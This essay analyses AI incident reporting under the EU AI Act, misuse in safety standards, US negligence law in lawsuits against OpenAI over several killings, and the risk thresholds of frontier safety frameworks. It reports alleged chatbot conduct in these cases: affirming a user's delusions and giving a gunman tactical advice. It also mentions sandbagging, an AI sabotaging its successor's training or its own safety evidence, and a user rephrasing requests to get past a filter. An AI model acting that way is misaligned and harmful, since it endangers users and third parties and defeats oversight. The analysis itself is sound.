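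None of this shows that hospitals should do without the software. Suppose the 10,000 scans contain 1,000 findings and that clinicians reading alone would miss 30% of them, whether or not the software would have flagged them. They would then miss 300 findings, and 30 patients would be seriously harmed. If clinicians overtrust the software, accepting its correct flags but catching only 40% of the findings it misses, 12 patients would be seriously harmed, 18 fewer than without it.

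But some of the 12 would not have been harmed without the software. Clinicians working alone would have caught 140 of the 200 findings that the software missed, and now they catch 80. The other 60 patients have lost a diagnosis they would otherwise have had, and 6 of them suffer serious harm. This is a risk transfer like the robotaxis', but nobody can tell in advance which patients will be worse off. That makes it easier to accept, since every patient can expect beforehand to benefit. The added harm is still a reason to raise the catch rate, because doing so would protect these patients without taking anything from the others.

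### The "without it" test

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains when a system has caused one. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft on 26 September 2025 but has not published a final version, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events as late as May 2026. The wording may therefore change. Incidents with the most capable general-purpose models fall under a separate duty.

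A serious incident under the Act is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The draft treats the incident as a cause if it is at least likely that "without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred". The words "in its concrete form" presumably cover cases where the incident only makes a harm happen sooner. A missed tumour that shortens a patient's life by two years would then count, even if the cancer would eventually have been fatal.

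The Commission gives four examples of indirect causes:

- Software analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision because of it, and the patient is harmed.
- Software classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor fails to detect a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and a lender refuses them a loan.
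- A recruitment system discards well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed.

In all four examples, a person or an organisation makes the decision that does the damage, and the Commission still treats the AI system as a cause. A provider therefore can't escape the duty just by pointing to the human who made the final decision. The loan example is less certain than the others, because the Commission elsewhere says that a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale. One mistaken refusal probably wouldn't qualify, but a system that excludes applicants from certain neighbourhoods would.

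The test depends on what "it" refers to. In the scan example with the 40% catch rate, 12 patients suffer serious harm. If "it" is the missed finding, the comparison is with software that flagged the tumour correctly, and all 12 cases pass the test. A provider might prefer to compare with a hospital that had no software. Only 6 cases then pass, because clinicians alone would have missed the other 6. When clinicians catch 70%, the first comparison gives 6 cases and the second gives none. The draft refers to the incident or malfunction, which supports the first reading. That reading is also better for an early warning system, because a provider can fix a type of scan that its software keeps missing even if doctors used to miss it too.

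Harm with more than one sufficient cause is a problem on either reading. Suppose one program misses a tumour, a second program from another company marks the same patient as low risk, and either error alone would have led the doctor to send the patient home. The harm would still have occurred if only one of the programs had made an error. If the test is applied literally, neither program caused the harm, and neither provider would have to report it.

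Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) make a related criticism in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. They argue that the draft assumes one system, one occurrence and a one-to-one link between cause and effect, whereas some serious harms arise from interactions between systems. Their examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which raised prices by reacting to one another, without any explicit agreement. They want the Commission to recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from such interactions as well as from a system acting alone. That would help with fuel prices but not with the two medical programs, which don't interact. To address those, the Commission would also need to count an error as a cause when it contributed to the harm, as MDCG does.

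### Paragraph 14 and the user's mistakes

The next paragraph of the draft, number 14, narrows the test for causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident is not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users".

The exclusion is best read as covering only "unexpected" errors. If experiments show that doctors often accept faulty advice, their acceptance is an expected error and the incident remains reportable. The exclusion would then cover stranger behaviour, such as a receptionist who runs scans through the software out of curiosity and tells patients the results. A provider could argue that it also covers a doctor who accepts a wrong reading, since the doctor has made an error. The Commission can't intend that, because doctors do this in two of its own examples.

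But "wrong, unexpected use" could mean use that is both wrong and unexpected, or use that is either one. If wrong use alone is enough, a provider could write in its manual that clinicians must read every scan independently before they look at the software's answer. Any clinician who skipped this step would be using the product wrongly, and the provider could treat the resulting harm as the user's fault. Few busy clinicians would follow the rule every time, so the rule would keep much of the harm out of the reports without preventing it.

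A harder case is an ambulance dispatcher who has lost trust in the software because of earlier, odd recommendations and overrides a good one, and someone dies as a result. The odd recommendations pass the "without it" test, because without them the dispatcher would have followed the good one. Whether paragraph 14 then excludes the case depends on whether the provider should have expected the dispatcher to lose trust. It probably should have, since people commonly stop relying on a tool after it gives bad results. But the last recommendation before the death was correct, and the software's log would show nothing wrong with it.

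MDCG's approach avoids some of these arguments, because it counts a mistake as an incident if the device's design contributed to it. The two sets of rules compare roughly like this:

| What happens | Medical device guidance | Draft guidance on Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acts on a wrong output and a person is seriously hurt | Report | Report |
| Someone catches the error in time | Report if it might have caused serious harm | No report, since no harm followed |
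| A confusing screen leads the user into a harmful mistake | Report | Depends on the reading of paragraph 14 |
| The causal link is possible but not likely | Report | Probably no report |

The second row matters most for systems with a human reviewer. In the original scan example, clinicians catch 140 of the software's misses and 6 patients suffer serious harm. Under Article 73, authorities would hear about 6 cases at most. If they also knew about the 140 catches, they could see how heavily the hospital depends on its clinicians and act before the catch rate fell. Collecting every correction would be impractical, but a provider could report the total.

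### Who has to report, and from when

The Commission also expects the deployer, which for dispatch software is the ambulance service, to inform the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident, and to inform the authorities as well. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties. The provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should help preserve evidence when software changes every few months, but only after someone has noticed the incident.

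These reports let authorities notice when the same thing has gone wrong in several places, but they don't determine who pays. Both the provider and the ambulance service may have work to do afterwards.

For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because the medical device rules already require reports of harm to health. The Commission's two medical examples would therefore normally be reported under the medical device rules. This is good for patients, since those rules also cover near misses and mistakes that poor design encourages. Dispatch software that isn't a medical device is subject only to Article 73's narrower reporting duty.

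Sources give different start dates for that duty. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for many of those regulated products.

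The disagreement comes from the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed much of the Act. It moves only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to the later dates. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until they apply, it is hard to see which providers would have to report, so the later dates are more convincing for Article 73 too. On that reading, if dispatch software contributes to a caller's death before December 2027, Article 73 does not yet oblige its provider to tell the authorities.

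## When does misuse belong in the hazard analysis?

A doctor who accepts a wrong reading is still using the software for the purpose its manufacturer intended. Other people use products in ways the supplier never wanted, and a few use them to hurt someone. Safety engineers analyse some of this misuse and leave the rest to security specialists, the police or no one.

### Readily predictable behaviour

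The usual test is whether the misuse is reasonably foreseeable. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, takes its definition from the 1999 edition of Guide 51. The term covers use that the supplier did not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". People stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs, and manufacturers can predict this even though they don't intend it, so the hazard analysis for a kitchen chair should include an adult standing on the seat.

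A label forbidding a misuse doesn't take it out of the hazard analysis if people would predictably ignore the label. This test stops a supplier from shrinking the boundary of the analysis by writing stricter instructions. Suppliers could arguably do that under the draft EU guidance on incident reports.

The definition doesn't exclude people who mean harm. Drinkers sometimes use broken glasses as weapons, and this is predictable enough that some pubs serve beer in plastic on match days. Car engineers, however, treat deliberate abuse separately.

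ISO 21448, the standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, includes foreseeable misuse. Its 2019 forerunner describes two ways for misuse to contribute to a crash. Misuse can coincide with bad behaviour by the car. For example, if a driver-assistance system drifts towards the next lane, an attentive driver would steer back, but one who is reading messages may not. Misuse can also trigger the bad behaviour, as when a driver switches on a system meant for motorways in a shopping street and the software fails to recognise someone crossing.

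The 2022 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* excludes from its scope cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The 2019 version defined feature abuse more narrowly, as an intentional alteration to how the system operates. A driver who climbs into the back seat while the car steers itself doesn't alter the system, so the older wording seems to keep this case in the analysis. The newer wording seems to exclude it, although people have filmed themselves doing this and any carmaker can predict that others will copy them.

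### Between safety and security

Carmakers deal with hackers under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning (ISO, 2021).

There is a good reason for the split. Safety engineers estimate how often something goes wrong, and the estimate stays roughly valid because faults and tired drivers don't study the safeguards. An attacker does. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. Against people who ask once and give up, it lets through one in a hundred. Against someone who rephrases the request 100 times, and if each attempt has an independent 1% chance, it fails with a probability of

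1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

An estimate based on ordinary users can be badly wrong about a determined user. Security engineers start from what an attacker wants and could do, and assume the attacker will look for the weakest point.

The two car standards divide some typical cases roughly like this:

| What happens | Label | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The driver uses the assistance system and watches the road | Intended use | ISO 21448 |
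| The driver trusts the system and reads messages | Foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 |
| The driver climbs into the back seat | Feature abuse | Apparently neither |
| A stranger hacks the car and disables its brakes | Cyberattack | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Someone sends a bomb across town in a robotaxi | Feature abuse | Apparently neither |

In the two cases that fall between the standards, someone acts deliberately but doesn't attack the electronics. The robotaxi that delivers the bomb works as its designers intended. Leaving that case to the police seems reasonable, since a carmaker can do little about it. The back-seat case is different because a cheap sensor could detect an empty driver's seat. Carmakers are free to fit one, but an engineer who works only from the scope of the two standards might never consider it.

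Planning a crime with a chatbot falls into the same gap, because a person can ask plain questions and get answers without breaching the system's security. Tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards is arguably an attack, and a security team would want to know about it.

### A product with a billion users

The test is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. It assumes that the supplier has an intended use in mind, but a chatbot has thousands, including recipes, tax questions and crime fiction. Its developer can more easily list the uses it forbids. In Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company has "a zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to assist violence. By the wording of the car standard, planning a shooting with ChatGPT would then be feature abuse and outside the analysis, while a novelist who asked the same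 questions as the shooter would be using it as intended. The developer sees only the words, so it can't reliably tell the two apart.

At the other end, almost any misuse becomes predictable once enough people use the product. Suppose one user in 100 million plans a killing with a chatbot's help each year. For a chatbot with a billion users that gives

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10

cases a year. For a program with 10,000 users, the same rate gives one case in 10,000 years. The users behave identically, but a sensible analyst would include the killing for the chatbot and leave it out for the program.

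According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI's own figures show that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 900 million users, or 1.35 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Yet when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in 2025, the company blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It also said that he had tried to get round the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI may have meant that his attempts to get round the safeguards were unforeseeable, but given its own figures, it could hardly have meant that suicidal users as a group were.

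If nearly every misuse is predictable, predictability can't help an analyst decide which ones to leave out. The analyst has to compare how often each misuse is likely to happen, how bad the result would be, and how much risk the chatbot adds beyond what would exist without it, which is called the marginal risk. A chatbot adds much more risk when the person using it would otherwise have given up than when they could have found the same instructions in a library in five minutes.

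A developer can predict that somebody will plan an attack without knowing who. That is enough for a hazard analysis, which deals with types of events, but a court may want to know whether the company should have foreseen this particular attack by this person.

### When someone else's crime breaks the chain

In the United States, a person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. If a third person committed a crime between the defendant's conduct and the injury, the defendant can dispute both the duty and the causation.

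To decide causation, courts often ask whether the crime was foreseeable. Suppose a landlord leaves the front-door lock broken after several burglaries, and a burglar walks in and attacks a tenant. Although the burglar chose to commit the crime, the lock is there to keep burglars out, so a court may well decide that the crime doesn't break the causal chain. The more specifically a safeguard targets a crime, the harder it is to call that crime unforeseeable. This reasoning appears in one of the complaints against OpenAI. Mother Jones reports its argument that ChatGPT must be dangerous if its makers "routinely identify its users as threats to human life".

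Besides foreseeability, many American courts, including California's, ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. If the tenant's attacker had a key, the broken lock contributed nothing. This test can also handle two causes that were each sufficient, such as two medical programs that both misjudge the same patient. The European Commission's "without it" test would excuse both programs, but a court could find that each was a substantial factor. Ordinarily, though, a claim still fails if the harm would have happened anyway.

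Duty is often a bigger obstacle for the victim. American law generally doesn't require a person to control someone dangerous or warn the potential victim, unless that person has a special relationship with one of them. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. The law professor Lior (2026) sets out the facts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his doctors at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided he should be confined and told the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He killed her, and her parents sued.

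The California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect others once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 more permit therapists to disclose a threat, and four recognise no such duty. Nobody has settled whether the duty applies to a company whose software reads a user's messages. (Some AI statutes have their own clauses on intervening actors, which the next section covers.)

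### Three attacks

Third-party victims or their families have sued OpenAI over three attacks. They accuse the company of different failures:

| | Florida State University | Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia | Greenwich, Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | April 2025: a gunman killed two people and wounded six | February 2026: an 18-year-old killed two relatives and six people at a school, then herself | August 2025: a man killed his mother, then himself |
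| Alleged role of ChatGPT | Gave practical help and encouragement | Deepened a fixation on violence | Confirmed delusions about the mother |
| Main alleged failure | Did not recognise or stop the planning | Did not tell the police about a known danger | Agreed with a delusional user |

The Florida plaintiffs focus on what ChatGPT told Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman, who has pleaded not guilty. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed, alleges that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages, and that it explained how to operate weapons and advised him on when the campus would be busiest (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*, CNN). In their complaint, they call the risk to the public "obvious and foreseeable". Mother Jones obtained chat logs and reports that they show Ikner getting tactical advice shortly before the shooting, so the claim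 that ChatGPT advised him doesn't rest on the complaint alone.

The Tumbler Ridge suits depend more on what OpenAI knew. According to the complaints described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), an automated system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the attack. The complaints allege that an internal safety team recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders vetoed this and closed the account. OpenAI has confirmed that it closed the account and didn't alert the authorities. It said at the time that the messages did not meet its threshold, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Chief executive Sam Altman has since apologised.

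The shooter opened a second account after the ban. The public didn't know what that account contained when the families sued in April 2026, so the claim about a deepening fixation is hard to assess from outside. British Columbia has also sued, and Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school.

In the Greenwich case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT told him she was watching him and that he could trust nobody but the chatbot. CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role* describes hours of video Soelberg posted of his conversations, in which the chatbot told him he wasn't mentally ill and affirmed his belief that his mother had tried to poison him through his car's vents. The public conversations do not show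 him discussing killing her or himself. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and listed its safety improvements, but did not address the merits of the allegations.

Soelberg's estate has also sued OpenAI, in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to throw out the case because the estate of his mother, Adams, was already suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed either of them a duty, or whether ChatGPT caused either death.

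### OpenAI's replies

In Florida, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Curley 2026, in Law360). This defense is harder to make for Tumbler Ridge, where the company had already closed the shooter's account over violent content. It can still argue that seeing disturbing messages in June did not mean it knew about an attack the following February.

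In the Canadian cases, the company also says that it shouldn't have to meet the standard for psychotherapists (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). This argument has some merit, because even trained therapists predict violence poorly, as Lior notes. A therapist also knows a limited number of patients, whereas an AI company receives messages from millions of strangers. Poddar had named his victim, but in many violent conversations the user names nobody, so it may be unclear whom the company should protect.

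Suppose an automated filter catches nine of the ten planned killings among a billion users and wrongly flags only one other user in a thousand, which is a million people. Human reviewers then clear 99.9% of the false alarms and keep all nine real cases. The police receive about 1,009 reports, and fewer than one in a hundred concerns a real plan. Reporting might still be worthwhile, since each report could save several lives. But the police would visit about a thousand innocent people a year because of something they typed, and such visits can go badly for someone who is already ill.

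Reporting a threat to the police might not prevent an attack. In the Tarasoff case, the doctors did tell the police, who let Poddar go. To show that the failure to report caused the deaths at Tumbler Ridge, the plaintiffs have to convince a court that Canadian police would have acted effectively on a warning eight months before the attack.

Lior nonetheless favours a narrow duty, limited to conversations that automated systems flag as dangerous. AI companies owe their users much less confidentiality than therapists owe their patients, so a warning is a smaller breach. Lior considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because a classifier flagged the messages and people then read them. In another suit, against Google, a father alleges that its systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son's suicide and never restricted it. The duty Lior favours would at least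 require someone to respond to such flags.

The main danger is that a duty triggered by knowledge gives companies a reason to know less. Both Lior and Fortune (2026) warn that companies might monitor less to avoid liability. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense now that the harm is well known, but no court has yet tested this on a chatbot company.

OpenAI's other main defence, which it gave to CNN, is that ChatGPT gave the Florida gunman factual responses with information widely available on the internet, and did not encourage illegal or harmful activity. Field (2026) reported in October that OpenAI has since argued in court that AI chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. This is a claim about marginal risk, and it is plausible for a question about how a safety catch works but weaker for a long conversation that combines many facts into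 a plan. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots make it far easier than ordinary internet use for a troubled person to move from violent thoughts towards action. That is a professional judgement about individual cases, and nobody appears to have measured the difference.

Factual information also raises the question of free speech. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that Chabba's widow has told the court the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her claims. She can cite an earlier suit against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over a user's self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in that case let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. But the victim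 in that case was the user, so it did not involve another person's crime.

OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT is a product. This matters because under American law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even without negligence. The argument would be unlikely to succeed in the EU, where the new Product Liability Directive counts software developers as manufacturers. OpenAI also wants the Tumbler Ridge cases moved. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company argues in one motion that British Columbia's courts and jurors are "best suited" to assess questions about the province's police, mental health care, gun laws and schools.

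As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on duty or causation in any of the three groups of cases. OpenAI asked the Florida court in November to dismiss the amended suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Its objections in the Canadian cases were also still pending in the latest reports.

### The same facts in a hazard analysis

OpenAI could win all of these cases and still have good reason to analyse how a conversation leads to a killing. Most of its replies have little bearing on that analysis:

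| Reply in court | Bearing on a hazard analysis |
|---|---|
| The company could not have known what this user planned | Little, since the analysis only has to predict that some users will plan attacks |
| The company had no duty to warn | None on whether a warning would help |
| The information was factual and publicly available | A good deal, because it affects how much risk the chatbot adds |
| ChatGPT is not a product | None |
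| The company is not a therapist | Some, because reviewers who predict violence badly are a weak safeguard |
| The case belongs in a Canadian court | None |

Leveson's rule puts whatever the designer has some control over inside the boundary, which would include much of the alleged path to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI controls how the model responds to talk of violence, which accounts its filter flags, who reviews them and when the company calls the police. It also controls part of what happens after a ban. An engineer might write the hazard as "a person whose account we closed for planning violence is using the service again". The company has confirmed that this happened, so engineers can work on it without waiting for a verdict.

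Checking every new user's identity would make it harder for banned users to return, but it would also end anonymous use for people who ask about abuse at home or an illness they want to hide. Comparing new accounts with banned ones would be less intrusive, but it would miss anyone who changes their phone and payment details. OpenAI has already changed the step that drew the most criticism. After the shooting, it committed to notifying the authorities about credible threats, and it says a human reviewer now checks flagged accounts to decide whether to report them. An analyst would want to know how many reports this produces, how many are wrong, and how long the review takes.

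Judge Seeborg's distinction between the two Greenwich deaths is also useful here. A developer might list "the model reinforces a user's delusions" as one hazard and respond by showing the user a crisis line. This could help a suicidal user, but it does nothing for a mother who doesn't know that her son thinks she is poisoning him. Listing harm to the user and harm to other people separately would show that the second has no safeguard, even if a court later decides that OpenAI owed the mother nothing.

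Company lawyers may object to listing predicted attacks in writing, because the list could help a plaintiff prove that the attacks were foreseeable. The risk is real, but the list would add little to what plaintiffs can already cite. Besides the Florida and Tumbler Ridge shootings, Mother Jones describes two attacks since 2025 that the attackers allegedly prepared with ChatGPT: a bombing in Las Vegas and a stabbing at a school in Finland.

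## Which harms do the risk thresholds for frontier AI leave out?

The attacks in Florida and at Tumbler Ridge killed ten victims in total, far below the scale of harm that leading AI developers consider when deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework for their most capable ("frontier") models. A framework names the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards it will require if a model has them. By the count in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, twelve companies have adopted one since September 2023, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A harm that the companies left out could therefore easily be left out of the law as well.

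### OpenAI's five criteria

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company commits to tracking three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A danger has to meet five criteria to join this list:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm |
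| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred |

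The plausibility criterion allows for indirect harm. In the weapons case, the path to harm runs through a terrorist who decides to release a pathogen. But a path through the small decisions of millions of people is harder to trace, and nobody can trace one to a harm they haven't thought of. The first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, included plans for a dedicated workstream to find new risk categories, including "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version provides for periodic reviews of the list of categories.

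Measurability is a bigger obstacle for slow harm. A tester can ask a model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure and score the answer the same day. But testing a model's abilities before release can't establish whether six months of evening conversations will lead a lonely man to drop his friends, because that depends on the man as well as the model. A company also has less reason to develop a test for a harm that isn't on its list, so a harm left off because it can't be measured may stay off. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list, of "research categories" that don't yet meet the criteria but that it wants to understand better. One is sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than it would in real use.

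OpenAI's severity criterion can cover scattered harm, because the thousands of deaths don't have to happen in one event or even in one year. If a chatbot gave fatal advice to three in a million of its billion users, 3,000 people would die and the harm would count as severe. The criterion excludes most harm short of grave injury, such as a lost friendship or a false belief, unless the economic damage is enormous.

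The "net new" criterion excludes familiar harms that AI only makes somewhat more common, such as bad medical advice, which people gave each other long before 2021. But OpenAI also asks whether the outcome was possible at the same scale, at the same cost and for the same kind of attacker, so some old kinds of harm can still qualify. For example, propaganda may well count as new if it involves a separate, tailored conversation with each of ten million voters, at a price a small group could afford.

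The last criterion excludes many slow harms. A cancer that appears twenty years after a dose of radiation could still qualify, if nothing could prevent it once the person had received the dose. Emotional dependence that builds over six months would probably not qualify, because someone could step in after two months. OpenAI's criterion covers only whether a remedy is feasible, and not whether anyone would notice the harm in time to use it, which is usually the harder question for slow harms.

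### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company dropped the category in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached the "medium" level. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model that posed more than a medium risk.

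OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit the criteria and that many of the risks from persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would address them through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for state laws on tracing AI-generated content. It didn't say which criterion persuasion fails, but severity seems most likely, since someone can manipulate an election without causing deaths.

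The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's framework now covers only specific, named and measurable threats. He agreed that persuasion partly needs a societal response but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility, and he was especially unhappy that persuasion hadn't even become a research category. He has a point, because OpenAI can at least look for patterns across accounts, while an election authority can't see what a chatbot is telling voters in private.

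OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, partly brought persuasion back. It lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three, but is still developing an approach for manipulation. It sets no levels of manipulative ability that would trigger safeguards, so no defined test result on manipulation would hold back a model's release. OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand, which is plausible for influence operations because they may be visible only as many accounts behaving alike.

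The new document doesn't replace the older one, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest. The company was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the highest tracked level of hacking ability in its upcoming Astra model.

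### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, "over the course of interactions", with harm on a severe scale. The quoted phrase could cover influence that builds up gradually, which a test of single replies would miss.

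In the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind says that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than other kinds and that society could defend itself. The company treats this as a reason to avoid security measures that would hold back innovation, but it keeps manipulation on its list of risks and recommends the same level of security as for weapons and cyberattacks. Considering a harm's slowness when choosing security measures seems better than leaving the harm out, because someone still has to assess it.

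Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, however, so somebody has to be using the model to manipulate people. OpenAI's examples are also organised campaigns. If a chatbot agrees with a delusional man until he kills his mother, as the estate alleges in the Greenwich case, nobody has set out to manipulate him. That kind of harm probably falls outside both definitions, even if it affects many people.

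Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe" harm, or for the lower tier of "significant but not severe" harm that it added in April 2026. The lower tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. It should help the company notice smaller disasters in the categories it covers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the highest threshold of the three. It uses "catastrophic risk" for harms "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, its benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic chose not to adopt any law's definition, and it leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

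Yet the policy also includes one of the most indirect harms in any of these documents. Anthropic considers the possibility that an AI system working inside an AI company could sabotage its successor's training, or the evidence about its own safety, and so make a later global catastrophe more likely. Nobody could say in advance who the victims would be, when they would be hurt, or how many people's decisions would come in between. OpenAI similarly tracks AI that speeds up AI research, because progress could become too fast for the company to oversee. So the companies are much more willing to follow a long causal chain to a possible disaster than to many small harms.

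### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two laws are similar because New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, insisted on rewriting her state's bill to follow California's law, though legislators negotiated the return of some stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

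They define catastrophic risk in the same words, which appear in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the following must all be true of the harm:

- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property exceeds $1 billion.
- The harm arises "from a single incident".
- The developer's model will "materially contribute" to it.
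- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

The legal figures are far lower than OpenAI's thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars, but the "single incident" condition excludes many harms. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 victims but covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators halved the number and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct". If someone used a model's expert help to poison ten people a week with a chemical weapon for three months, there would be 130 victims of what looks like one course of conduct, but a developer could now argue that there were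 thirteen or more incidents, each too small to meet the threshold.

The same problem arises with money. An AI agent that tricks two million people out of $600 each has taken $1.2 billion. Theft by deception is on the list of crimes, but the total counts only if the whole fraud is one incident. New York's Act defines 16 terms but doesn't define "incident" on its own.

"Materially contribute" is probably easier to satisfy than the European Commission's "without it" test. If either of two programs would have caused the harm alone, both could have contributed materially, even though removing just one would not have prevented the harm. Neither state specifies how large a contribution has to be.

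Both laws also exclude harm from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the general kind of AI model that includes chatbots. A California Legislature analysis lists this exemption among the changes made before SB 53 passed. The exemption resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion and the company's defence in the Florida case. It is sensible to rule out other foundation models as sources, since otherwise every developer could point to its competitors' models. The word "form" matters because a plan that combines forty public facts may not exist in a similar form anywhere.

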